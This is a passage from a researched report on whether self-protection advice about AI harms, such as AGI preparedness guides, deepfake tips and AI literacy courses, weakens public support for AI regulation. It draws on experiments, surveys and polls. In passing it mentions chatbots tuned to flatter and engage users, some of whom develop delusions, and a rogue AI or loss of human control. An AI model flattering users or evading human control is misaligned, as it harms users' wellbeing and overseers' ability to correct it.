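The studies gave people different tasks, which probably explains much of the conflict. Participants in Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein's experiments decided yes or no on an expensive tax and could adopt something cheaper. Those in Iran and Australia rated a series of measures without having to choose between them. Study 2 supports this explanation, because reading about the green energy nudge without being able to choose it had no detectable effect either.

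The appeal of a cheap alternative can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Japan, New Zealand and *Costly Distractions* had none to choose. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that being asked to propose solutions in *Costly Distractions* may have led people to repeat the kind of measure they had just read about. That would explain the proposals better than it explains the results from Japan, where people only completed a checklist.

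How closely the measures are related also matters, but perhaps only when people see one as a substitute for the other. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore restricted their second experiment to energy measures, asked separately about energy policies and other climate policies, and found no crowding out for either. Their Iranian and student participants had rated systemic measures as clearly more effective, so they may have had no false hope about individual ones. But the Australian public rated individual and systemic measures about equally, and their support didn't fall either.

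The choice of outcome measure can hide an effect or make it look larger. People have a strong reason to look for an excuse to oppose a carbon tax that costs their household $60 a month. If some people turned against the tax, average support for a list of policies that also includes investment in public transport might still barely change. A yes-or-no question is more sensitive to people who were close to changing their minds.

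Sample size also accounts for some of the disagreement. The combined effect in the carbon tax experiments was 0.30 standard deviations. The first experiment by Ghasemi and colleagues, with roughly 100 people in each group, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. The second, with roughly 200 in each group, could detect differences down to about 0.27, only slightly below the combined effect. The results from Iran and Australia are therefore good evidence against a large effect of reading about individual measures, but weak evidence against a small one.

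Together, the experiments suggest that a cheap measure is most likely to weaken support for an expensive policy when people can adopt it instead of the policy, and when they overestimate what it will achieve. Reminders of past behaviour can also weaken support, but less reliably.

### From reducing emissions to protecting oneself

These findings apply most directly to individual actions that might make AI itself safer, such as choosing a chatbot from a company with a better safety record. Someone who did that might feel entitled to oppose an expensive regulation, just as people who had checked off their energy-saving actions resented a tax on individuals. A person who stores water mainly helps their own household, so they have less reason to feel they have done their share for everyone else.

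False hope could also weaken support for mandatory AI testing if readers wrongly thought that backups and strong passwords would deal with most of the danger. But household supplies seem less likely to create false hope than a green energy default, because storing food for a blackout plainly does nothing to prevent it.

The retirement policies in Study 3A come closer to self-protection. Money in a worker's own savings plan protects that worker from poverty in old age, and offering the savings default first reduced support for expanding Social Security from 59% to 41%. But both policies help people cope with old age rather than preventing it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be private insurance competing with a public scheme to compensate victims of AI-enabled fraud. Such insurance might well reduce support for the public scheme without reducing support for preventing the fraud.

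Chater and Loewenstein also cite older research by Elke Weber on American farmers. Those who had adapted their practices to climate change were less supportive of government climate policies than those who hadn't, and a later study in Argentina found a similar pattern. These farmers had protected themselves, whereas the Norwegian farmers only watched a video about it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign farmers to adapt. Farmers who dislike government intervention may be quicker to protect themselves, as some American preppers seem to be, so the comparison can't show that adapting changed their minds.

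## Personal preparation for AI disasters

Several writers who expect very capable AI soon have published guides to preparing for it. Most of the guides concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task at least as well as an educated person. Most of their advice protects only readers, their families or their savings, so the guides are the clearest examples of a self-protection framing for AI.

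### What the guides recommend

Norman lists five kinds of disaster short of extinction: an AI-enabled pandemic far worse than Covid, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, a rogue AI that causes havoc online until people contain it, large-scale riots, and serious international conflict over AI. The passwords, backups and supplies described earlier would help with some of these. For a pandemic, Norman recommends a reusable respirator, since shops could sell out quickly. A suitable mask costs about £20–£40, but it works only if it fits, so the owner should learn to check the seal and preferably be clean-shaven. Others in the household will probably need different sizes.

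Similar advice has reached people who don't read AI forums. *Practical Preparedness Checklist* (Torres, 2026), presented in the last session of an introductory AI course at California State University, Fullerton, lists supplies for short disruptions, including drinking water, food for three to seven days, and small banknotes in case cards fail.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was more worried about people overreacting. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) is asked whether there is any equivalent of stocking up on canned goods, and he recommends nothing beyond what readers should have done anyway. He thinks AI is very likely to end in catastrophe if people build AGI reasonably soon, but he still tells readers to live a normal life. His reasons are that a normal future might still happen and that living as if there were no tomorrow stops being fun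 within months.

The advice in John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) depends at least as much on AI going well as on it going badly. Levin recommends avoiding motorcycles, because medical advances may soon add many years to the life a 35-year-old would lose in a crash. He also suggests spending time with elderly relatives, who may not live long enough to benefit from those advances. Only his advice to copy irreplaceable files to offline drives resembles ordinary disaster preparation.

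In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends getting to know well-informed people, building up savings, and seeking citizenship of a country likely to control AI wealth.

| Writer | Emergencies | Money | Work and family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | Ordinary precautions only | Keep saving; avoid large debts except a mortgage | Have children; don't abandon your job yet |
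| Todd | A safe place outside the city and a supportive community | Save more; consider long-term, fixed-rate debt | Learn skills that AI makes more valuable |
| Levin | Offline copies of irreplaceable files | Spend more now and save less for the distant future | Don't rush into having children; build relationships |
| Norman | Respirator, computer security, one to two weeks' supplies | Spend a few hundred pounds on preparation | Help prevent bad outcomes |

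The writers also disagree about how preparation should feel. *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan*, a newsletter article, encourages readers to embrace the "prepper identity" that its author believes everyone has, while Norman wants them to finish a list and move on.

### Preparing for the "messy middle"

Norman argues for a short list of preparations, which would matter only in what Norman calls the "messy middle", where things go badly wrong but a prepared person still does better. Stored food won't help if AI kills everyone, and nobody will need it if life carries on much as before. Since nobody knows which disaster to expect, Norman favours cheap measures that would help in several. People with enough space and money could store one or two months' supplies instead of two weeks', but the extra benefit is less clear.

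Todd makes a similar argument in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*. Some people think AGI will bring either death or such abundance that nothing they do now will matter. Todd replies that they should plan for the futures their choices can affect, unless they are something like 99% sure those futures won't happen.

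A hypothetical household shows why the threshold is so high. Suppose a respirator and two weeks' supplies cost £300 and would be worth £5,000 to the household in a messy-middle disaster, but nothing otherwise. If the chance of such a disaster is 15%, the supplies are worth £750, whether the other 85% is mostly extinction or mostly normal life. If the chance is only 1%, they are worth £50, and the household should not buy them.

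*Do you want a first-principled preparedness guide*, a forum post, argues that people should compare what a measure costs with how much risk it removes. This reasoning counts against bunkers, because they are expensive and, judging by the American Civil War, even a civil war kills few civilians. Stored food and blankets did little for the people Hurricane Katrina killed, most of whom died from drowning or injuries. These comparisons are useful for ordinary disasters, but an engineered pandemic could kill a far larger share of civilians than the American Civil War did.

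### Keeping a job and building wealth

Much of the advice is about how AI might make people's work worthless, a danger that food and water can't help with. Todd's *How not to lose your job to AI*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2025, starts with a case in which automation helped workers. As cash machines spread from the mid-1990s, the number of tellers per bank branch fell from 21 to 13. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment kept rising until 2008. Online banking then automated much more of the job, and employment fell.

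Todd expects AI to follow the same pattern, first raising the value of whatever it can't do and later perhaps replacing that too. He recommends learning to use AI on real problems, manage people, get things done in government, or do complex physical work. He also advises caution about long training programmes.

How long this strategy would work depends on a small difference in assumptions. Todd cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which average wages rise about tenfold by 2037 and then collapse as AI takes over the last human tasks. If the model instead assumes that 1% of tasks will always require people, wages keep rising indefinitely. Todd advises earning and saving as much as possible before any collapse.

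Career advice also dates quickly. In 2023 Mowshowitz told readers that, on the margin, they should learn to code rather than something else. Two years later Todd considered coding's prospects much less certain, even though he thought AI could then handle only software tasks of about an hour. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Norman's supplies don't depend on such forecasts, because a bag of rice will be as useful in a blackout next year as it is now.

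The writers disagree most about saving. Levin thinks money will buy relatively little extra happiness in a much richer future, and none if AI kills the person who saved it, so he suggests taking a family trip to Italy now. Todd points out that AGI might not come soon, in which case people who had spent their savings would have no pension. He adds that if it does come, returns on investment could rise enormously, and money might buy things unavailable today, such as extra years of healthy life. He says that even a fairly large chance of money becoming useless justifies spending only about 1% or 2% more than usual.

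*How much money should we be saving for retirement* takes a position between saving nothing and saving more than normal. Mowshowitz notes that Americans can withdraw money early from a retirement account for a 10% penalty plus tax, so they can save without counting on a normal old age.

Of these preparations, investing in AI seems the most likely to turn people against regulation, because shareholders gain when AI companies grow, whereas people who store water gain nothing from a blackout. The policy in the worked example above was worth 50 to the person and cost 40. If it also reduced the value of their AI shares by 20, its total cost would be 60 and they would oppose it, even though the shares had not made them any safer. Mowshowitz advises against investing in AI companies that might be short of funds, because the money would speed up AI development.

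Private savings against AI unemployment might also reduce support for a basic income, much as the retirement savings default reduced support for Social Security. Todd notes that people with more money would depend less on government redistribution. He expects strong political pressure for redistribution in a democracy, but that pressure would be weaker if the people best able to organise it had already secured their own future.

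Individual wealth can't settle who controls AI, either. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1% of it could provide $500,000 for everyone on Earth. The essay is therefore less concerned with poverty than with humanity's collective position.

American citizenship is even harder to share. Todd guesses that it might take five to seven years to get after arriving on a work visa. He has not moved to the United States himself, and calls the move too much of a personal sacrifice. Citizenship helps only the people who can get it and does not make AI safer for anyone else.

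### Bunkers and the people who build AI

Some wealthy people in technology have prepared on a much larger scale, but news stories often overstate the connection with AI. The best-known case is Ilya Sutskever, who was chief scientist of OpenAI. According to people who were present, he told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that going into it would be optional.

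Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, explain that Sutskever expected governments to want AGI so badly that its creators would need protection. The bunker would therefore have sheltered them from other people rather than from AGI itself. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI answered a request for comment sent outside normal hours. Futurism gives a fuller version of the conversation, in which a surprised researcher interrupts to ask about the bunker. Both reports draw on interviews by the journalist Karen Hao, so they don't independently confirm each other, and neither shows that anyone built a bunker.

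Harrison Dupré, in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, describes three other cases.

| Person | What the reports establish | What they don't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | He has called an underground space of about 5,000 square feet at his Hawaiian compound a "little shelter" | That he is building it because of AI |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | He told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, medicine, gas masks and land in California | That AI was his main reason, or that he still has the supplies |
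| Peter Thiel, a founder of Palantir | Journalists reported in 2017 that he had a New Zealand passport, and he owns property there | That he will flee there because of AI |

The potassium iodide, antibiotics and gas masks on Altman's list suit a nuclear war or an epidemic better than an attack by a superintelligent machine, though Harrison Dupré presents his supplies as protection from an AI apocalypse. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

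The writer Douglas Rushkoff met billionaires who wanted his opinion of their bunker plans. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, he argues that they hoped to earn enough money to insulate themselves from the damage they were doing by earning it. Szasz's worry about inverted quarantine would be more serious for these men than for an ordinary household, because they have far more influence over the danger. Rushkoff's account is first-hand, but it can't show whether they would have behaved more responsibly without a bunker to rely on.

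Sutskever's talk of a bunker did not make him complacent about how OpenAI was run. In November 2023, months after his remark, he was one of the people behind Altman's brief removal as chief executive, over concerns that included a lack of transparency.

People outside the AI companies can also make large preparations while supporting prevention. One of the "super preppers" profiled by Business Insider builds shelters and gives a third of his income to AI safety groups, though he may be very unusual.

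### Krueger's objection to resilience

Elon University's 2026 study *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* takes a broader view of preparation. Its organisers asked what cognitive, emotional, social and ethical capacities people would need as AI played a larger part in their decisions, work and daily lives, and what would make whole systems more resilient. They published more than 200 essays in response. The reasoning behind these questions is that people will need resilience because AI will change their lives a great deal even without a catastrophe.

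Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that the questions assumed humans would still exist. He expects AI to surpass people at everything in roughly five years unless something changes, and thinks extinction could be more likely than not. Extinction might happen quickly, through a rogue AI, or after people gradually lose control. He writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

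Krueger is right about what would follow from extinction, but his conclusion depends on extinction happening. Even if the chance of that were 60%, the other 40% would include futures in which a respirator or a second skill was useful, and in the household example a 15% chance was enough to justify the supplies. His argument is much stronger as a claim about priorities. Extinction would destroy everything that resilience is meant to protect, so people who take the risk seriously should put most of their effort into preventing it.

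The two aims conflict only when they need the same time, money or attention. Norman's week of preparation is about 2% of a year, which leaves plenty of time to campaign. A government could face a harder choice, because the officials writing a national resilience plan might otherwise be negotiating Krueger's ban.

Preparation may sometimes help people contribute to prevention. Todd suggests that people who have prepared may be better placed to help others, and Mowshowitz advises readers to stay healthy and solvent in case they later get a chance to influence events. Todd, who was running 80,000 Hours when Covid arrived, moved to the countryside in time but regrets that the organisation's advice on helping with the pandemic came out slightly too late to get much attention. His example supports acting early on good information, though it doesn't show that moving made him more useful to others.

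### Which AI harms a person can survive

Whether resilience is worthwhile depends heavily on the harm. The table below lists harms roughly in order, from those that individuals can often avoid to those they can't.

| Harm | What one person can do | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to personal accounts | Use strong security and keep offline backups | When attackers target a bank, hospital or employer that holds the data |
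| A cyberattack on power or payments | Live on stored food, water and cash | After a week or two |
| Losing a job to AI | Learn other skills and draw on savings | When wages fall across the economy and savings run out |
| An AI-enabled pandemic | Wear a respirator and avoid other people | When supplies run out or essential services fail |
| War or widespread riots | Leave dangerous areas, if they can afford to | When the conflict spreads |
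| Permanent loss of human control over AI | Almost nothing | Almost immediately |
| Human extinction | Nothing | Immediately |

Krueger's objection holds fully for the last row and nearly as well for the one above it. It is weak for the first two rows, since backups and bottled water are worth having even if there is a substantial risk that AI will later kill everyone. In the middle rows, individuals can improve their chances for a while but depend on what everyone else does. For example, someone with a good respirator still needs other people to keep the water running.

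Much of the resilience that matters in these cases is therefore public. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new AI risk materialises. This is close to Norman's rule for households, but a government can apply it to vaccine factories and power grids. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues for preparing now for many challenges besides misaligned AI, because people can't always leave them to future AI systems. Neither kind of preparation can replace stopping a dangerous system before anyone releases it.

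Krueger's gradual scenario is the hardest to place in the table, because a harm could move down the table over time. People with savings and adaptable skills might do very well during the early years of automation while humanity as a whole lost influence over AI. They could feel reassured by their success until it was too late for savings or skills to help. A sudden blackout would give them less false comfort, because they would see their supplies running out.

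### What the writers say about prevention

The guides' writers mostly see no conflict between preparing for AI disasters and preventing them. Norman calls helping to improve humanity's situation one of the best things readers can do. Greenberg, the founder of the website Clearer Thinking, advises people to adapt to AI and also to consider giving to nonprofits that work on its dangers. These writers generally think some AI disasters are both preventable and survivable, two beliefs that the survivalists and activists of the 1980s did not combine.

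One reader of Levin's post thought most of the advice was harmless, but argued that the real problem was the power of the people who control AI, and that such advice amounted at best to passively accepting disenfranchisement. Levin replied that governing AGI was much more central to his research than individual preparedness, and added, "We absolutely need both."

Levin's reply shows that he doesn't trade personal preparation off against governance, but he had studied AI risk for years before writing a list for everyone else. Someone who finds the list first may never read his work on governance. Todd's article on jobs is explicitly about how individuals can position themselves, not how society should respond, though he says this could make them better able to help society. A worried office worker could follow all its advice on skills without learning about any proposed AI law.

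Levin's list also shows how optimism about AI could weaken efforts against climate change. He tells readers not to go overboard on environmentalism because, he says, AGI will provide much better tools for fighting climate change in the 2030s and 2040s. He still thinks everyone has a duty to care for the planet, and his examples are personal sacrifices, such as taking slower public transport, rather than climate laws. But a reader who believed that AI would soon fix the climate could easily apply the same reasoning to a carbon tax.

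## Advice to users on AI scams, deepfakes and chatbots

The guides to preparing for AGI mostly concern disasters that may never happen, but some AI harms are already here. Fraudsters clone people's voices, fake videos circulate online, and some heavy users of chatbots develop delusions. Officials and companies tell the public how to guard against these harms, and their advice reaches far more people than any guide to AGI. If framing AI risk as a matter of self-protection weakens support for regulation, this advice could do more damage than the AGI guides.

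### What officials and companies advise

A fraudster with a short recording of someone's voice can use AI to imitate it, phone a relative and ask for money. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify who is calling. Norman's household checklist has a similar rule. The FBI also told people to look for small flaws in images and videos, such as distorted hands.

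Chatbot companies often rely on short notices. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) collects several. OpenAI's notice reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Character.ai reminds users that the AI is not a real person, and Replika, a companion app, warns that AI "is not equipped to give advice". In August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long conversations.

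AI literacy courses take more effort. They teach how AI systems work, how to use them and how to judge their effects. According to Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, the University of Helsinki created a free course in 2019 that aimed to teach the basics to 1% of EU citizens.

### How well people detect deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic images, videos or recordings that AI has generated or altered. Most tests of whether people can spot deepfakes use about half fake items, so random guessing would be right about half the time. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people two sets of 40 videos. Participants judged 63% of the videos correctly in the first set and 60% in the second, while detection software had scored at least 87.5% on the first set. Participants overestimated their accuracy by about 12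 percentage points.

Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a particular video is real. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers recognised 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but felt equally sure about both.

The largest study of voices, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. (Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.) Players recognised 71% of the fake voices, about the same as in a similar game in 2021, although the best commercial fakes fooled them more often. But they accepted only 64% of the real voices as real, down from 73%. The later game used different recordings and volunteers, which could explain part of the fall. If the rest is a real change, people have become more suspicious without getting better at catching fakes.

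That suspicion would cause problems in ordinary life, where most calls are genuine. Suppose one in 100 urgent calls from a relative is fake, and a listener judges voices as accurately as these players did. Out of 1,000 calls, the listener would catch about 7 of the 10 fakes but would also reject about 355 of the 990 genuine calls.

A code word avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the caller sounds. It can still fail if the family forgets it or a frightened parent doesn't think to ask for it. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) found that people judged 68% of voices correctly when they could concentrate and 66% while doing a second task, which is mildly reassuring about distraction. But a laboratory task is much less upsetting than hearing one's child ask for bail money, and none of these experiments tested code words.

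### What training adds

Training helps, but less than one might hope. Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after each video, then showed them the same videos again. Participants still judged only 68% correctly in each set. They changed their answers on about three videos in ten, sometimes from right to wrong.

In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could learn to recognise fake faces. They gave 524 people either general training (a five-minute video and ten practice questions) or shorter training on the flaws of one image generator. Everyone then judged new images, some real and some made by that generator.

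| Generator | General training: correct before and after | Specific training: correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57%, 68% | 58%, 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65%, 72% | 65%, 79% |
| GRAM-HD | 73%, 77% | 70%, 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88%, 81% | 89%, 97% |
| GPT-5 | 75%, 76% | 82%, 94% |

Among the 342 people who returned five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly. The generator-specific training is hard to use outside an experiment, because people who receive a suspicious photograph don't know which generator made it. General advice is more realistic, but it did not help people judge GPT-5 images and made them worse at judging Stable Diffusion images. The experiment also had no untrained group, so practice alone may account for some of the gains.

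Other results are mixed. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared five short lessons among 1,200 Americans and reported gains of up to 13 percentage points. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, found that tips on technique improved both people's ability to detect deepfakes and their confidence in that ability. But Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, found that a brief lesson had no direct effect on how well 1,361 people in Switzerland judged ten-second clips.

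Lessons on chatbots aim to change habits rather than perception. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a chatbot for a science task, at least in the short term. Pupils who had not attended often struggled to write good prompts and challenge unsatisfactory answers. Such training is useful, but pupils who learn to question wrong answers about science may still be vulnerable to months of flattery from a chatbot.

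### The argument that advice shifts responsibility

The psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla objects to relying on users in such cases. Jutla's *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility* (2026), a letter to *Innovations in Clinical Neuroscience*, responds to a case report about a woman whose delusions involved a chatbot. The report suggested better AI literacy as one way to prevent such delusions, but Jutla points out that the woman already had extensive experience with the technology and "a firm understanding" of how it works.

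One patient can't show that literacy never helps, but Jutla's main argument is that companies create the danger. They choose a conversational design that makes software seem like a person, tune it to keep people engaged, and advertise it as close to superhuman. Users who treat it as an oracle are responding much as the design and marketing encourage them to. Jutla compares this with gambling, where the industry steered research and policy towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices. The oil industry's promotion of personal carbon footprints is similar.

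Maitra and colleagues make a broader version of the argument. They accept that disclaimers may be sensible, but ask why companies let teenagers use apps that are misleading enough to need disclaimers. They note that Replika had no effective age verification when they wrote. They also argue that moral criticism of users crowds out political demands because public debate has limited room for both. Their evidence for this claim comes from climate debates, where experiments on individual and systemic measures have produced conflicting results.

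Jutla could be right about responsibility even if Maitra and colleagues are wrong about crowding out. A company can owe its users a safer product whether or not its disclaimers reduce support for regulation. If crowding out is weak, it makes sense to keep the advice and also demand the safer product.

Users can do almost nothing about some harms. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of AI models. The Next Web's report *PHP rushes out emergency patches* estimates that 70% of websites use PHP. Website operators or their hosting companies had to install the fixes. Visitors couldn't do this themselves, and usually couldn't tell whether a site had been fixed.

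News of the PHP flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before operators could respond. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* says the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

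Users could have limited the damage from a break-in by not reusing passwords, and stored food might have helped if shops had lost their payment systems, but neither would have closed the flaws. A public campaign about the flaws would have needed to address operators, or governments that could require operators to install urgent fixes quickly.

### The case for helping users now

A law on voice cloning could take years, and people may get scam calls before then. Knowing that the company behind the software was to blame does not help someone who loses their savings to one. Regulation would not stop every fraudster either, since some use software that anyone can download and run. A family code word is free and requires no agreement with the developer, so it would be hard to justify withholding this advice in order to keep people angry.

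Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia go further and argue that literacy gives the public more power over AI. They cite a media literacy programme that contributed to adolescents' intention to take part in civic life, and two British campaigns. One campaign led the Home Office to drop a discriminatory algorithm, and the other led the government to abandon an algorithm for grading A-level exams during the pandemic. The exams example is weak evidence for literacy courses, because students needed no training to notice that their grades had fallen. But it does show that people can oppose an automated system effectively once they see how it affects them.

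Research reviewed in *Understanding support for AI regulation* finds that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks such as surveillance or discrimination. A course that covers such risks could therefore build support for regulation, but a course on writing better prompts might not. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a literacy exercise scored higher overall than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but the two groups scored almost the same on AI ethics. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia worry that where governments provide no courses, people learn from technology companies, which have an interest in making AI look attractive.

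Familiarity can also make users resist safer products. When OpenAI released a less flattering model in 2025, many users complained. People who know a chatbot well may want fewer restrictions on it, at least if they don't think they are at risk themselves.

### What the public wants from platforms and governments

In *Public support for misinformation interventions depends on perceived fairness, effectiveness, and intrusiveness*, King, Phillips and Carley (2025) asked 1,010 American social media users to each rate eight of ten measures against misinformation. They randomly assigned people to read either that the government would carry out the measures, usually by requiring platforms to act, or that the platforms would do so themselves.

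People favoured measures that inform users, including media literacy programmes, labels on false posts and notices to people who had posted misinformation. They were less keen on removing posts or banning repeat offenders, even though many thought bans would be fairly effective. Perceived fairness predicted support about twice as strongly as perceived effectiveness.

Several of the popular measures put the work on companies, so the results don't clearly show a preference for self-protection over regulation. A platform has to check a post before labelling it, for example, and participants also strongly supported fact-checking all advertisements. They seem to have wanted companies to do more while leaving users free to decide what to read. Overall they preferred platforms to act voluntarily, though for most individual measures, including literacy programmes, it made no significant difference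 who was in charge.

King and colleagues asked people to rate each measure separately, so the survey can't show whether offering literacy programmes reduces support for rules. In the green energy experiments, support for an expensive measure fell when people could adopt a cheap one instead. A legislator who funds a school course instead of regulating platforms would offer voters that kind of choice.

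### Whether confident users want less regulation

No experiment appears to have tested whether AI or media literacy training changes support for regulating platforms or AI. The closest evidence is a survey of 1,361 people in Switzerland in September 2023, reported in *Support for deepfake regulation* (Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta, 2025). People who felt able to spot deepfakes were slightly more supportive of regulation, contrary to the paper's hypothesis and to what risk compensation implies. Each extra point of confidence on a seven-point scale went with 0.05 points more support, so the most confident people would be about 0.3 points more supportive than the least confident, other things being equal.

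If confident people support regulation less because they see less danger, that comparison could have hidden some of the effect, since it held perceived risk constant. But confidence had almost no relation to how much risk people saw for politics or the economy, and only a weak one for the media, so there is little sign that feeling able to spot fakes made people think society was safe from them.

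Concern for other people may explain why. Respondents thought deepfakes influenced the Swiss public more than themselves (4.7 versus 3.5 on a seven-point scale). Support for regulation also rose much more with perceived risk to the media than with perceived risk to oneself. Someone who is confident they can spot a deepfake can still want rules to protect their grandmother. Concern for others preserved support in a similar way in the worked example.

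Advice could weaken support for regulation by making people too distrustful. Swiss respondents who trusted politics and the media more were slightly more supportive of regulation. If warnings about deepfakes teach people to doubt genuine recordings and their publishers, some may also doubt that a regulator would be honest. This is speculative, but it is a reason to teach people how to confirm that something is real as well as how to spot fakes.

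These Swiss results are all correlations. People who follow the subject closely may be both more confident and more supportive of rules, without either causing the other. Vogler and colleagues also cite an American study by Jang and Kim, in which people who thought fake news affected others more than themselves favoured media literacy programmes but not regulation.

The Swiss researchers may already have data for a better test. Their survey on regulation and their experiment with a literacy lesson each had 1,361 participants, so the two articles may describe the same people. If the questions on regulation came after the lesson, comparing participants who had the lesson with those who didn't would show whether it changed support for regulation. A null result would be hard to interpret because the lesson had no direct effect on detection and so may not have made anyone feel safer.

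## What experiments on AI risk messages have tested

Researchers and campaigners have tested several other kinds of messages about AI risk, and some results are relevant to whether self-protection advice affects support for regulation. Those results are hard to interpret without knowing how much people supported AI regulation before reading any message.

### Support before the message

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28. Country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, and the United States averaged 5.40.

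Participants also saw pairs of hypothetical proposals and chose the one they preferred. The proposals differed at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or expected it to affect them badly.

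Many people may not feel strongly about these preferences. Respondents chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time and the second 44%, so coming first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming at safety did. This order effect is common in such surveys and doesn't distort the averages, but it suggests that some people weren't comparing the options closely.

American polls from 2026 also found that majorities worry about AI or favour rules for it. Most of these polls come from news organisations and research centres, including Fox News, Pew Research Center (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) needs more caution, because the institute advocates stronger AI rules and chose the questions.

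| Pollster | When | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | May 2026 | 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 71% of likely voters supported mandatory safety testing before release |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% more excited |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI |
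| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly |

The institute's own results depended heavily on how the question was asked. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose a ban on AI more powerful than today's, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

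Many people evidently picked the ban to avoid having no rules at all. The green energy default similarly drew support away from the carbon tax by giving people a milder option. But safety standards are a form of collective governance, so this result doesn't show that household advice would have the same effect.

### What high agreement can hide

An experiment can hardly detect a rise in support for a policy that nearly everyone already supports. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 6% disagreed. A message that persuaded everyone who was unsure would raise support by less than ten points. Support can rise further in groups where it starts lower. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should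 be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement.

Support has plenty of room to fall, but a question that mentions no cost may also fail to detect a drop. The person in the worked example above stopped supporting a policy that cost 40 once preparation had cut its value to 35. If a pollster makes the policy seem to cost 5, the same person will say yes both before and after reading the checklist.

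Polls that do mention a drawback of AI rules usually describe one for the country as a whole. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that registered voters chose rules on AI even if the United States might lose its lead. People may find that trade-off easier to accept than a higher monthly bill.

Agreement with a message is also weak evidence that people prioritise the issue. In AP-NORC's *2026*, a December 2025 poll, Americans named up to five issues they wanted the government to work on. About seven in ten mentioned the economy, 44% immigration and 41% health care. When AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in its September poll, eight in ten said the government should prioritise keeping it under human control. Someone can hold both views without ever voting, donating or writing a letter because of AI.

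Supporters also have no obvious party to turn to. In the September poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either party more. This distrust could weaken people's belief that they can influence politics, and so encourage them to prepare privately.

### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would move people to act. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and they openly want more public pressure for AI rules. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

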